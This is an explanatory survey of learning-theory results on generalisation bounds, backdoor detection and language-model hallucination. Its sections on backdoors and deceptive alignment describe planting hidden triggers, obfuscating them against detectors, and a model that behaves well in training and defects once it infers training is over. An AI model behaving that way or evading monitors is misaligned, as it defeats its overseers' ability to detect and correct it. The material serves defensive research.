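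To construct the surrogate, they randomly redraw some of the bits of every training input and average over the resulting classifiers. This hardly changes the true error, and the surrogates form a class with uniform convergence. For 40-bit inputs and 10,000 examples, redrawing 24 bits gives a bound of about 0.004 on the expected gap of the original classifier. The method requires finding a suitable surrogate, and in this example they could rely on knowing the correct labels for all inputs.

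Another approach considers only functions that fit the actual sample exactly. A classifier that fails on the reversed sample does not fit that sample, so the bound no longer has to cover the two together. In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved a guarantee of this kind for linear regression with Gaussian data, and used it to show that norm-based bounds can explain why some predictors do well even after fitting noise exactly. Both replies show that Nagarajan and Kolter's examples do not rule out every use of uniform convergence, but neither gives a bound for an ordinary deep network.

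### Paying for a hypothesis in bits

A bound can also penalise each function separately, according to the length of its description. Suppose that, before seeing any data, the company fixes a code that describes each function by a string of bits, and no description is the beginning of another. If h has a description of K(h) bits, the sum of 2^(−K(h)) over all functions is at most 1, by Kraft's inequality. The company can therefore divide its allowed failure probability δ among the functions and give h the share δ · 2^(−K(h)).

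By the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, the gap of a fixed h exceeds ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to h's share and solving for ε gives the gap allowed for h. By the union bound, the probability that any function exceeds its allowance is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

L(h) ≤ Lₙ(h) + √((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

This is the Occam bound, named after Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. If every function has the same description length, it is essentially the earlier bound for a finite list. If the lengths differ, the class can be infinite, and a function with a short description gets a good guarantee no matter how many complicated functions the class contains.

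For a filter that takes 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) to describe and n = 1,000,000 labelled replies, with δ = 0.05, the gap is at most

√((5,545 + 3) / 2,000,000) ≈ 0.053.

An uncompressed network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits, and the same formula gives a bound of 3.3, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. In general, the bound is below 1 only if the description takes less than about 2.9 bits per training example. The small Inception network takes about 53 million bits uncompressed and was trained on 50,000 examples, so its description would have to shrink by a factor of more than 360 to get below that limit.

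The Occam bound can also be lower for true labels than for random ones. There are 10ⁿ ways to label n images with ten classes, so almost every random labelling takes about 3.3 bits per image to describe. A network that fits those labels must have a description about as long, because anyone with the images could use it to recover the labels. The bound is then about 1.07, and it has to be high because the true gap is 0.9. A network that fits the true labels may have a much shorter description, which would give a lower bound.

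Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains how to compute such a bound. One trains a model with any optimiser, measures its training error, compresses the model and uses the file size, with a small correction, as K. The shortest possible description is generally not computable, but any file that reproduces the model gives a valid upper limit on its length. In the best example Wilson cites, Lotfi and colleagues (2022) bound the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6 per cent, with probability at least 95 per cent. If compression changes the network's outputs, the guarantee applies to the compressed version.

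A company that only wants to know its filter's error rate is still better off with a test set. The Occam bound is more useful as an explanation, because it connects good performance on new data to a property of the trained network.

### Averaging over many networks

The code amounts to a prior that gives h the weight 2^(−K(h)), and any other prior P chosen before seeing the data would do as well, with ln(1/P(h)) in place of K(h) ln 2. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) traces the bound in this form to work by David McAllester in the late 1990s. McAllester went on to develop PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a whole distribution Q over functions. In one standard form, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

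L(Q) ≤ Lₙ(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)),

where L(Q) and Lₙ(Q) are the average true error and training error of a function drawn from Q. People call Q the posterior, but it does not have to come from Bayes' rule.

If Q puts all its probability on one function h, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)) and the result is almost the Occam bound. The bound improves when many functions do equally well, because specifying a large region of good settings takes fewer bits than specifying a single point in it. Suppose 2²⁰⁰⁰ settings of the filter's weights, each with an 8,000-bit description, have the same training error. If Q is uniform over these settings, the divergence is 6,000 bits, and the bound on the gap falls from 0.053 to 0.046.

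### Bounds for language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the one that came next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, uniform guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so a bound at or above that level is vacuous.

Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded loss, but the loss here can be arbitrarily large. One remedy is to mix the model's predictions with a uniform distribution. If a tenth of the probability is spread uniformly over 50,000 tokens, the loss on each token is at most about 18.9 bits. The Occam bound then applies with its square-root term multiplied by about 18.9. If the model's description takes one bit per hundred independent examples, the bound is about 1.1 bits above the training loss.

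*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, including some with over 800 million parameters. Lotfi and colleagues compressed the difference between the random starting weights and the trained weights, since a short random seed can reproduce the starting weights. Low-rank updates, which store each change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, alone gave vacuous bounds on the share of tokens for which the model's first guess is wrong. Training within a low-dimensional subspace alone did not compress the models as much as possible. Combining the two methods gave the best bounds.

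Larger models were more compressible and had better bounds. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that larger models are not simply better at regurgitating their training data. The bounds support this for average performance, but a model can generalise well on average and still reproduce particular passages word for word.

These first bounds treated each document as one independent example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), also by Lotfi and colleagues, points out that there are too few documents for this to work well. The bounds were non-vacuous only for heavily compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text, so it was unclear what the bounds implied about better models. Counting tokens instead of documents allows a much longer description of the model. If a corpus has ten million documents of 1,000 tokens each, 2.9 bits per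 document comes to about 3.6 megabytes, and 2.9 bits per token to 3.6 gigabytes. By counting tokens, the paper obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters, compressed after ordinary training.

But neighbouring tokens are not independent. *Learning Theory (Formal, Computational or Statistical)*, an online notebook last updated in 2025, criticises almost all of learning theory for assuming i.i.d. data. Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, partly solves the problem by comparing each token's loss with its expected loss given the text before it. The resulting bound covers new continuations of passages already in the corpus, but not new passages, which the weaker document-level bound does cover.

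The amount that the simple bound adds to the training loss also doesn't shrink as models grow. Developers who follow the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with more parameters and data, use about 20 tokens per parameter at any size. At 4 bits per parameter, the description is therefore always 0.2 bits per token, and the bound adds about 5 bits to the training loss. *Larger language models provably generalize better* (Finzi et al., 2025) improves on this by taking account of how much the loss varies. This variation and the error that compression introduces both fall as models grow. Wilson, a co-author, cites the result as evidence that bounds of this type describe the scaling laws.

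### Wilson's case that nothing needed rethinking

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". Wilson replies that description length is such a measure and that the theory behind it is decades old. Description length applies only to the function that training produces, whereas VC dimension and Rademacher complexity depend on the whole function class.

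Wilson illustrates the point with a polynomial of degree 150, trained with a penalty that grows steeply with the power of x:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1.

When the data lie on a straight line, the line itself is the good fit with the smallest penalty. When the data are pure noise, the polynomial can use its higher powers to fit the noise exactly. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias, because it favours some functions over others without ruling any out. Gaussian processes, a much older method, also reproduce the results of the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels. They fit every training label and still do reasonably well on new images, with test error rising as more labels are random.

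Wilson thinks even SGD is not essential to generalisation. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until some fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalised competitively. He argues that this is probably because weight settings that generalise take up far more volume than those that overfit. He grants that other features of deep learning remain poorly understood, including how networks learn useful representations of their inputs.

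This is a good answer to the objection that classical theory cannot accommodate large networks, but a less complete explanation of why they work. The Occam bound takes the size of the compressed file as given, and that size can be measured only after training. The theorem does not predict that training on photographs will produce a compressible network, or that a larger network will be more compressible than a smaller one. Wilson himself calls the question about larger networks open, and whether Bayesian arguments can answer it is disputed. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents the random-label experiment as a reason to look beyond classical theory, but it dismisses only bounds that count parameters, which Wilson also rejects.

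### What next-token loss leaves out

Suppose the company's chatbot has a loss bound of 8 bits per token, well below the 15.6 of uniform guessing. This guarantees that the model predicts text like its training corpus much better than chance. But the corpus contains threats and scams as well as helpful answers, and a perfect predictor would continue a scam with more of the scam. The loss measures how well the model matches what people wrote, including text the company wouldn't want its chatbot to write.

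The bound also describes the model before the company turned it into a chatbot, and conversations with users have a different distribution from the corpus.

Even on the original distribution, the bound is almost insensitive to rare behaviour. Two models might differ only in a rule that makes one of them write something harmful in one context in a million. If the rule takes a kilobyte to describe and the corpus has ten billion tokens, the rule adds less than a millionth of a bit per token to the description. It raises the average loss by at most 0.00002 bits. Because the bound includes an allowance of several bits per token, the two models have practically the same guarantee.

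The company could instead apply the Occam bound to a loss that measures the model's behaviour, such as 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. People would then have to judge the replies that the finished model gives to its training prompts. If they can judge a million of those, they can judge a million replies to fresh prompts instead and get a tighter guarantee without compressing anything. Either way, the guarantee would apply to the average over prompts like those in the sample.

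A preference for short descriptions only slightly narrows what a network might do on other prompts. Up to 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ functions can have 8,000-bit descriptions, and any two of them with the same training error get the same bound, regardless of what they do on other inputs. As Levine argues, predicting what a network will do on unfamiliar inputs requires knowing which algorithm the network learned.

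## Detecting inputs that set off a planted behaviour

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when an input contains a particular trigger but normally on almost all other inputs. Suppose the company buys its filter from a contractor, and someone there has altered it to pass one kind of harmful reply. If such replies are rare enough, the change hardly affects the filter's average error, so a bound on that error cannot reveal it.

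### What a clean test record establishes

The company could test the filter on fresh replies and look for failures. If the filter fails on a fraction p of replies from D, the chance that n independent tests show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, gives

p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, after n tests without a failure, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, this limit is 0.03 per cent, which allows up to 3,000 failures in ten million replies, the number given each day.

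Like the VC bound, the rule assumes that later inputs also come from D. An attacker who knows the trigger can break this assumption by sending it as often as they like, however rare it is in D. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them would also break it. Paul Christiano, executive director of the Alignment Research Center, writes in *Returning to ARC* that current AI systems are already fully aware when people are evaluating them. His colleague Hilton (2024) argues in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that training has a similar problem, because methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback improve average performance but give no good guarantee for the worst case.

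### A game with a random trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can find by examining the model alone. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore asked whether a defender could do better by examining each input as it arrives. Their game uses a class F of functions that output 0 or 1, and goes as follows.

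1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D and an original function f in F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* in F. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender also gets a full description of the function and as many further inputs from D as they want, and must accept or reject.

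The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one, and also wins if f* breaks the rules. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and call either one the original, and the defender could not tell which was which. The defence also depends on the attacker committing to f before seeing x*. Suppose each function in F marks exactly one reply as harmful, giving F a VC dimension of only 1. An attacker who already knew x* could let f mark x* and let f* mark some other random reply. Whether given f or f*, the defender would then receive a function that marks one random reply, together with an unrelated random reply, and could only guess which function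 it was.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a related game in which the attacker chooses the inputs but has less control in other respects. A defence also exists in this game whenever the VC dimension is bounded.

### Why rarer backdoors are easier to catch

With unlimited computing time, the best confidence the defender can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where d is the VC dimension of F and Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The proof gives explicit constants: the defender can always reach 1 − 15dε, and some attacker can hold them to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these values are above one half. The defender is therefore almost certain to win only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

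For the linear filter, with d = 3 and ε at one in a million, the defender wins more than 99.99 per cent of the time. For a network with a VC dimension of ten million and the same ε, some attacker can ensure that the defender does no better than guessing. The theorem guarantees 95 per cent confidence for that network only if ε is below about one in three billion. A smaller ε helps the defender but makes testing harder, because rarer failures take more tests to find.

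The attacker's side of the proof uses a set of d inputs that F shatters. The attacker makes D uniform over these inputs and picks f at random from the 2ᵈ labellings. After receiving the trigger, the attacker reverses only that input's label. The new function is in F because F contains every labelling, and it differs from f with probability 1/d. Reversing one label of a random labelling gives another random labelling, so the defender receives a random labelling and a random input whether or not a label was reversed, and cannot tell which happened.

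With three replies at the corners of a triangle, for example, the defender might receive a line that marks only the first corner as harmful, and have to judge that corner. The original line could just as well have marked no corner as harmful. If ε must be smaller than 1/d, the attacker gives d − 1 of the inputs probability ε each, puts the remaining probability on the last input and never attacks there. The defender then has to guess only when one of those d − 1 inputs comes up, which gives the limit of 1 − (d − 1)ε/2.

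The defender tries to predict what the original function would have output on the suspicious input. They draw m − 1 inputs from D, record the outputs of the function they received, and use only these input-output pairs to predict the output on the suspicious input. They repeat this with new samples and take a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the received function's actual output, they reject the input.

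A prediction method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 is wrong with probability at most d/m, so larger samples improve the predictions. But a larger sample is also more likely to include an input on which f* differs from f. Christiano and colleagues set m to about 1/(5ε), so that at most one sample in five contains such an input, and voting over enough samples makes the effect of those samples negligible. The remaining chance of losing comes from prediction errors and is at most 3d/m, which is less than 15dε. For the linear filter and an ε of one in a million, each sample would contain about 200,000 replies, but the filter supplies the labels, so nobody has to judge them.

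Another strategy avoids learning a new function from samples. Let f′ be the function the defender received. They draw one function h at random, with probability proportional to

P(h) exp(−m · dist(h, f′)),

where P is a prior and dist is the fraction of inputs on which two functions differ. They reject if h and f′ disagree on the suspicious input. Replacing f by f* changes each distance by at most ε, so it changes the probability of drawing any particular h by a factor of at most exp(2mε). The attacker therefore has little influence over which function the defender draws. With a suitable prior, the chance of losing is worse only by a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues consider this strategy more promising in practice, partly because a defender could approximate it by sampling weights near those of the given model.

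### When the defender has limited time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so the theorem does not show that the defence is practical. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if, for small enough ε, the defender can win in time polynomial in the length of the input and in 1/δ. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learning algorithm to make the predictions.

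An efficiently defendable class is not always efficiently learnable. One example is a class of 2ᵏ random functions on strings of k bits. Any two of them almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* close enough to f, and the defender wins by always accepting. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, because their outputs follow no pattern. The example is contrived, and Christiano and colleagues did not find a natural class with the same property.

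Some classes are not efficiently defendable. Boolean circuits are programs built from simple logical operations, and are about as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues assume that a strong form of obfuscation exists, which rewrites programs so that no efficient observer can distinguish the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Together with another standard cryptographic assumption, this lets an attacker change a circuit's output on a single input so that an efficient defender, even given the whole circuit and the trigger, can do only negligibly better than guessing at detecting the change.

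Far more is possible statistically than computationally here. Circuits with descriptions of a billion bits have a VC dimension of at most a billion, because there are at most 2 to the power of a billion of them. If inputs are 100 bits long and equally likely, one altered input has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A defender with unlimited time would lose with probability below 10⁻¹⁹, but as circuits and inputs grow, no polynomial-time defender does usefully better than a coin flip. VC bounds show that the data contain enough information to catch the attacker, but they do not limit the time needed to extract it.

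*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) describes a defence that replaces the model's output with one that is accurate on average, without deciding whether a trigger is present. Efficient defences of this kind exist for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial.

### Checking the depth of a decision tree

For decision trees, the defender can win without learning anything. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time, and the results determine a path to a leaf, which holds the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached by testing k different bits receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. The defender rejects an input if its leaf is too deep.

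To see why this works, suppose each tree has at most s leaves, and call a leaf small if it receives at most a fraction δ/s of inputs. Small leaves together receive at most a fraction δ, so the defender rarely rejects an input to the original tree. For the same reason, the trigger probably reaches a large leaf (one that isn't small) in the original tree. The two trees disagree on every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both trees, so these inputs make up at most a fraction ε of all inputs. This fraction is also at least the product of the two leaves' fractions. If ε is below δ²/s² and the trigger's leaf in the original tree is large, its leaf in the backdoored tree must therefore be small, and the defender rejects.

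With 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.01, the defender rejects any input whose path through the tree contains 17 or more different questions, and the method works for ε below one in ten billion. The check takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its output.

Similar checks can fail on other programs. For example, Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats a check for logical operations receiving an unusual combination of inputs. The formula differs from the original on a single input, yet on random inputs every operation receives every combination at least one time in eight.

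### A model that misbehaves without an attacker

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can act against its developers later. In the analogy, the training process takes the place of the attacker, D is the training distribution, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which f* stops cooperating.

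Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why the theorem at first looks encouraging. The argument assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is roughly the VC dimension d. If the rate ε at which the two models differ were large compared with 1/d, the bad behaviour would show up during training and developers would train it away. A deceptive model that survives training should therefore have a small ε, and the defender can win in that case.

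But the guarantee covers only triggers drawn at random from D. A deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about whether it was still in training. For example, it might wait for news of an event that happened after its training data ended. Such an input may have almost no probability under D.

Learning new copies of the model is also less reassuring here. In the game, a copy that learns from ordinary inputs recovers the original function because the attacker had to make an odd change to it. If ordinary training produced the deceptive model, the same training might make the copies deceptive too, and they would all vote for the same bad output. The Alignment Research Center therefore suspects that learning and voting relies on this difference between the game and real training. It has similar doubts about other methods that favour "normal" functions, because deceptive strategies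 may be simple and general.

A mechanistic defence might work better if it could detect the computation that identifies when the model is no longer in training. Obfuscation could make this computation hard to detect. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but trained networks are already very hard for people to understand. Developers have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can observe the whole training process. Extra information would also help in the circuit construction, where a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger. The Alignment Research Center proposes studying games in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation.

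### Backdoors planted through training data

The obfuscation result applies to an attacker who can write the function directly. Many real attackers can only add bad examples to the training data, which makes hiding a backdoor harder. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves a VC guarantee against such attackers. If the learner can calculate and minimise the worst error any allowed trigger could cause, a sample size roughly proportional to the relevant VC dimension is enough either to learn a robust classifier or to reject the training data as corrupt.

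Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who use only labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers. If the model then responds correctly to new triggers, the training procedure must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can learn the rule by running the same procedure. It also follows that if no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker cannot install it this way.

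Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models were right on 86 to 94 per cent of new sequences, and the defender's on 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both stayed near 50 per cent. The attacker's models still classified 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

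Examples of triggers are hard for the defender to get. Kaneko also tried triggers made of one to ten strings that all had to appear, and used an existing search method to propose likely triggers. The method produced good enough examples for up to eight strings, but with ten, most runs did not reach 95 per cent accuracy within 10,000 examples. A company that has never seen its filter fail would also find it hard to get examples.

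### Detectors tried on real networks

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a runtime detector that needs no examples of triggers. It samples many settings of the weights near those of the trained model, much as the defender in the game could sample nearby functions. For each setting, it measures the loss on a set of trusted inputs and on the suspicious input, where the trained model's own output counts as the correct answer. If the same internal processes handle both, the two losses should rise and fall together across the settings. A weak correlation suggests that different processes produced the output on the suspicious input.

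One of their language models gave a hostile reply whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The researchers scored each detector by how often it rated a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Their detector scored 0.98, while four methods that examine the network's activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. Their detector also scored 1.00 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors. But on image models trained on data with only 0.1 per cent poisoned examples, it scored 0.63 on a different scale, where 0.5 means no better than no defence. It also needs trusted inputs for which people can vouch for the model's internal processes as well as its answers.

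*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared each of eight backdoored models with a fine-tuned counterpart, and in all eight the group of inputs containing the trigger stood out. But these successes may depend on how people planted the backdoors. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that backdoors from pretraining may use a model's normal machinery, in which case detectors that look for unusual activations would miss them. Keenan and colleagues do not use activations, but their method also relies on the model processing triggered inputs differently from normal ones.

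### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to estimating how often a model fails without waiting for failures to appear in tests. Its post *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. 4o4-ai's summary of the post, also titled *competing with sampling*, gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing all three together would take about 10¹⁸ random trials. Someone who understood the model well enough to know that the conditions were independent could estimate each from about three million trials and multiply the results. But if the conditions tended to occur together, the estimate could be far too low, so the method depends on that understanding being correct.

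*Low probability estimation*, a talk about the Alignment Research Center's work, reports that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. The centre conjectures that, given suitable information about a model's structure, such methods can always do at least as well as sampling. The team has since moved to studying simpler networks with random weights. According to the centre's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, developers would eventually train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour was acceptably low. Christiano gives the centre about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

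## Why pretrained language models state falsehoods

Results such as the VC theorem limit how often a trained model can be wrong. Learning theory also gives a minimum rate for one kind of error, the plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, that language models sometimes produce. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. They argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a fixed corpus, would lead to such errors even if every sentence in the corpus were true.

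The argument developed from a theorem about facts that follow no pattern, which Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The later paper derives a similar result from a general link between generating text and classifying it.

### From generating text to judging it

Let X be a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E. The corpus is a sample from a distribution p over X that never produces errors. Pretraining fits a distribution q to the corpus, and the model generates text by sampling from q. Its error rate, err, is q(E), the probability that a generated text is an error.

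Now consider a classification task. Half the texts come from p and have the label "valid". The other half come uniformly at random from E and have the label "error". Because a language model gives every text a probability, anyone can use it as a classifier for this task, by calling a text valid if q(x) is above 1/|E| and an error otherwise. Here |E| is the number of errors. Let mis be the classifier's misclassification rate. Kalai and colleagues prove that

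err ≥ 2 · mis − |V|/|E| − κ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when erroneous texts far outnumber valid ones. The last term is the calibration gap, κ = |q(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of texts the classifier calls valid. It measures the difference between how often the model generates texts from A and how often p does.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier labels an error as valid, the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The same text has probability 1/(2|E|) in the classification task, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to mis.

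The classifier can also reject valid texts. Let B be everything outside A. Since p produces only valid texts, these mistakes add p(B)/2 to the classifier's error rate. The model generates texts from B with probability at least p(B) − κ. At most |V|/|E| of this probability is on valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and the model gives each one in B a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is on errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

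For example, suppose X contains only the 365 possible statements of one person's birthday, and none of them appeared in the model's training data. If the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, every statement falls below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It classifies the false statements correctly and the true one incorrectly. The true statement makes up half the task, so mis is 1/2. The set A is empty, so κ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365, both about 99.7 per cent.

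### Why pretraining makes models calibrated

A model that repeats random documents from an error-free corpus never makes errors, and neither does one that always answers "I don't know". This is consistent with the theorem because both usually have a large κ. If a tenth of the documents that p produces are not in the corpus, the model that repeats documents has a κ of 0.1, which is just enough to bring the theorem's lower bound on the error rate down to zero.

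Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that pretraining keeps κ small. Pretraining aims to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the expected value of −log q(x) when x comes from p. Suppose we multiply the probability that q gives each text in A by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one. The derivative of the loss with respect to s at s = 1 is q(A) − p(A), so if κ is not zero, a slightly larger or smaller s would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small κ.

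This argument concerns the expected loss on new text. A model that repeats its corpus has a very low training loss, so the argument also assumes that pretraining does not just memorise the corpus. However, matching one overall proportion is much easier than learning which texts are true, and even a model that gives every text the same probability has a κ of zero.

OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but they matched less closely after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on a multiple-choice test is different from calibration of generated text.

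### Facts that follow no pattern

Classification is hardest when the data contain no useful pattern. Kalai and colleagues model facts without such a pattern as questions whose correct answers are random and independent of one another. In the corpus, some questions appear with an answer and others with "I don't know", which counts as a valid response.

If the questions are about birthdays, the class of possible answer keys has a VC dimension at least as large as the number of people. To see this, pick one date for each person and consider the statement that it is their birthday. These statements can be labeled true or false in any combination. As in the no-free-lunch argument, a learner cannot infer anything about some people's birthdays from data about other people's.

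If a person's birthday is not in the corpus, we can treat the true date as drawn at random after training. A classifier that accepts k of the 365 dates then rejects the true one with probability 1 − k/365 and accepts, on average, a fraction k/365 of the false ones. True and false statements each make up half the task, so the expected error is one half for any k. The theorem doubles this error, which gives a floor equal to what statisticians call the missing mass, the probability that the next birthday statement concerns someone whose birthday is not in the corpus.

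We can't observe the missing mass directly, but Alan Turing's estimator approximates it by the share of the sample that appears exactly once. If we remove a random statement from the corpus, the chance that the rest doesn't contain it is exactly that share. The removed statement is much like a new one, so the same share estimates the chance that a new statement is missing from the corpus.

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the corpus answers exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. With probability at least 99 per cent,

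err ≥ sr − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − κ,

where w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Suppose the corpus contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then sr is 0.2, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015. A model with κ = 0 therefore gives a wrong birthday at least 18 per cent of the time. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed floor would be below 8 per cent. The paper also constructs a calibrated model that, for the larger corpus, errs at most about 20.1 per cent of the time, so the floor could not be much higher.

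The 20 per cent is a share of statements, not of people. The unavoidable errors also concern people whose birthdays are missing from the corpus, and the model may have memorised every birthday that appears there only once.

This lower bound does not apply to facts that the corpus repeats. Kalai and Vempala note that most articles are cited in several places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of invented references. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) studies this cause as a problem of using limited memory to record which statements are facts. In that setting, accepting fewer false statements requires rejecting more true ones, which resembles the trade-off between hallucinating and refusing too often.

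### Rules that a model cannot represent

A model can also fail because no setting of its weights captures the rule. Let G be the set of classifiers that an architecture can produce with any weights and any threshold, and let opt(G) be the lowest misclassification rate among them. Since mis cannot be below opt(G),

err ≥ 2 · opt(G) − |V|/|E| − κ.

Neither more data nor a low VC dimension reduces opt(G).

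Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model should continue with "her mind", and with "his mind" if the sentence starts with "He". But it sees only "out of" in both cases. For questions with C options and one right answer, the calibration term disappears and the bound is

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt(G).

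With two options and an opt(G) of 1/2, a trigram model must be wrong at least half the time.

Counting letters may be a modern example. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes counting harder. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

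### Experiments with controlled facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen exactly once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. This is compatible with the bound because miscalibration rose too. Some of these errors probably occurred because bigram models are weak, since models that used more context hallucinated less.

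They then fine-tuned four small language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies. They deliberately made a model miscalibrated by repeating a few training examples many times. In one T5 model, repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times late in training reduced hallucination by roughly 40 per cent. The model's accuracy when asked for specific facts stayed about the same, whereas it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

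Repetition late in training made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Only early repetition reduced hallucination, by 8 to 10 per cent. Both results are consistent with the theorem, because miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate but not necessarily the actual rate. Miao and Kearns did not try to confirm the exact inequality in these models, and they found that the strength of the relationship varied with the model and the data. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for publication, so it was not a fully independent check.

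### What happens without the assumptions

Real corpora contain errors and express the same fact in many ways. Kalai and colleagues expect both to make hallucination more common than their bound requires. But real facts also have patterns, which can make hallucination less common. Kalai and Vempala give the example of people who eat the same lunch every day, which would let a model predict their next lunch.

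Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's original setting. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because all the training data are true. They prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates.

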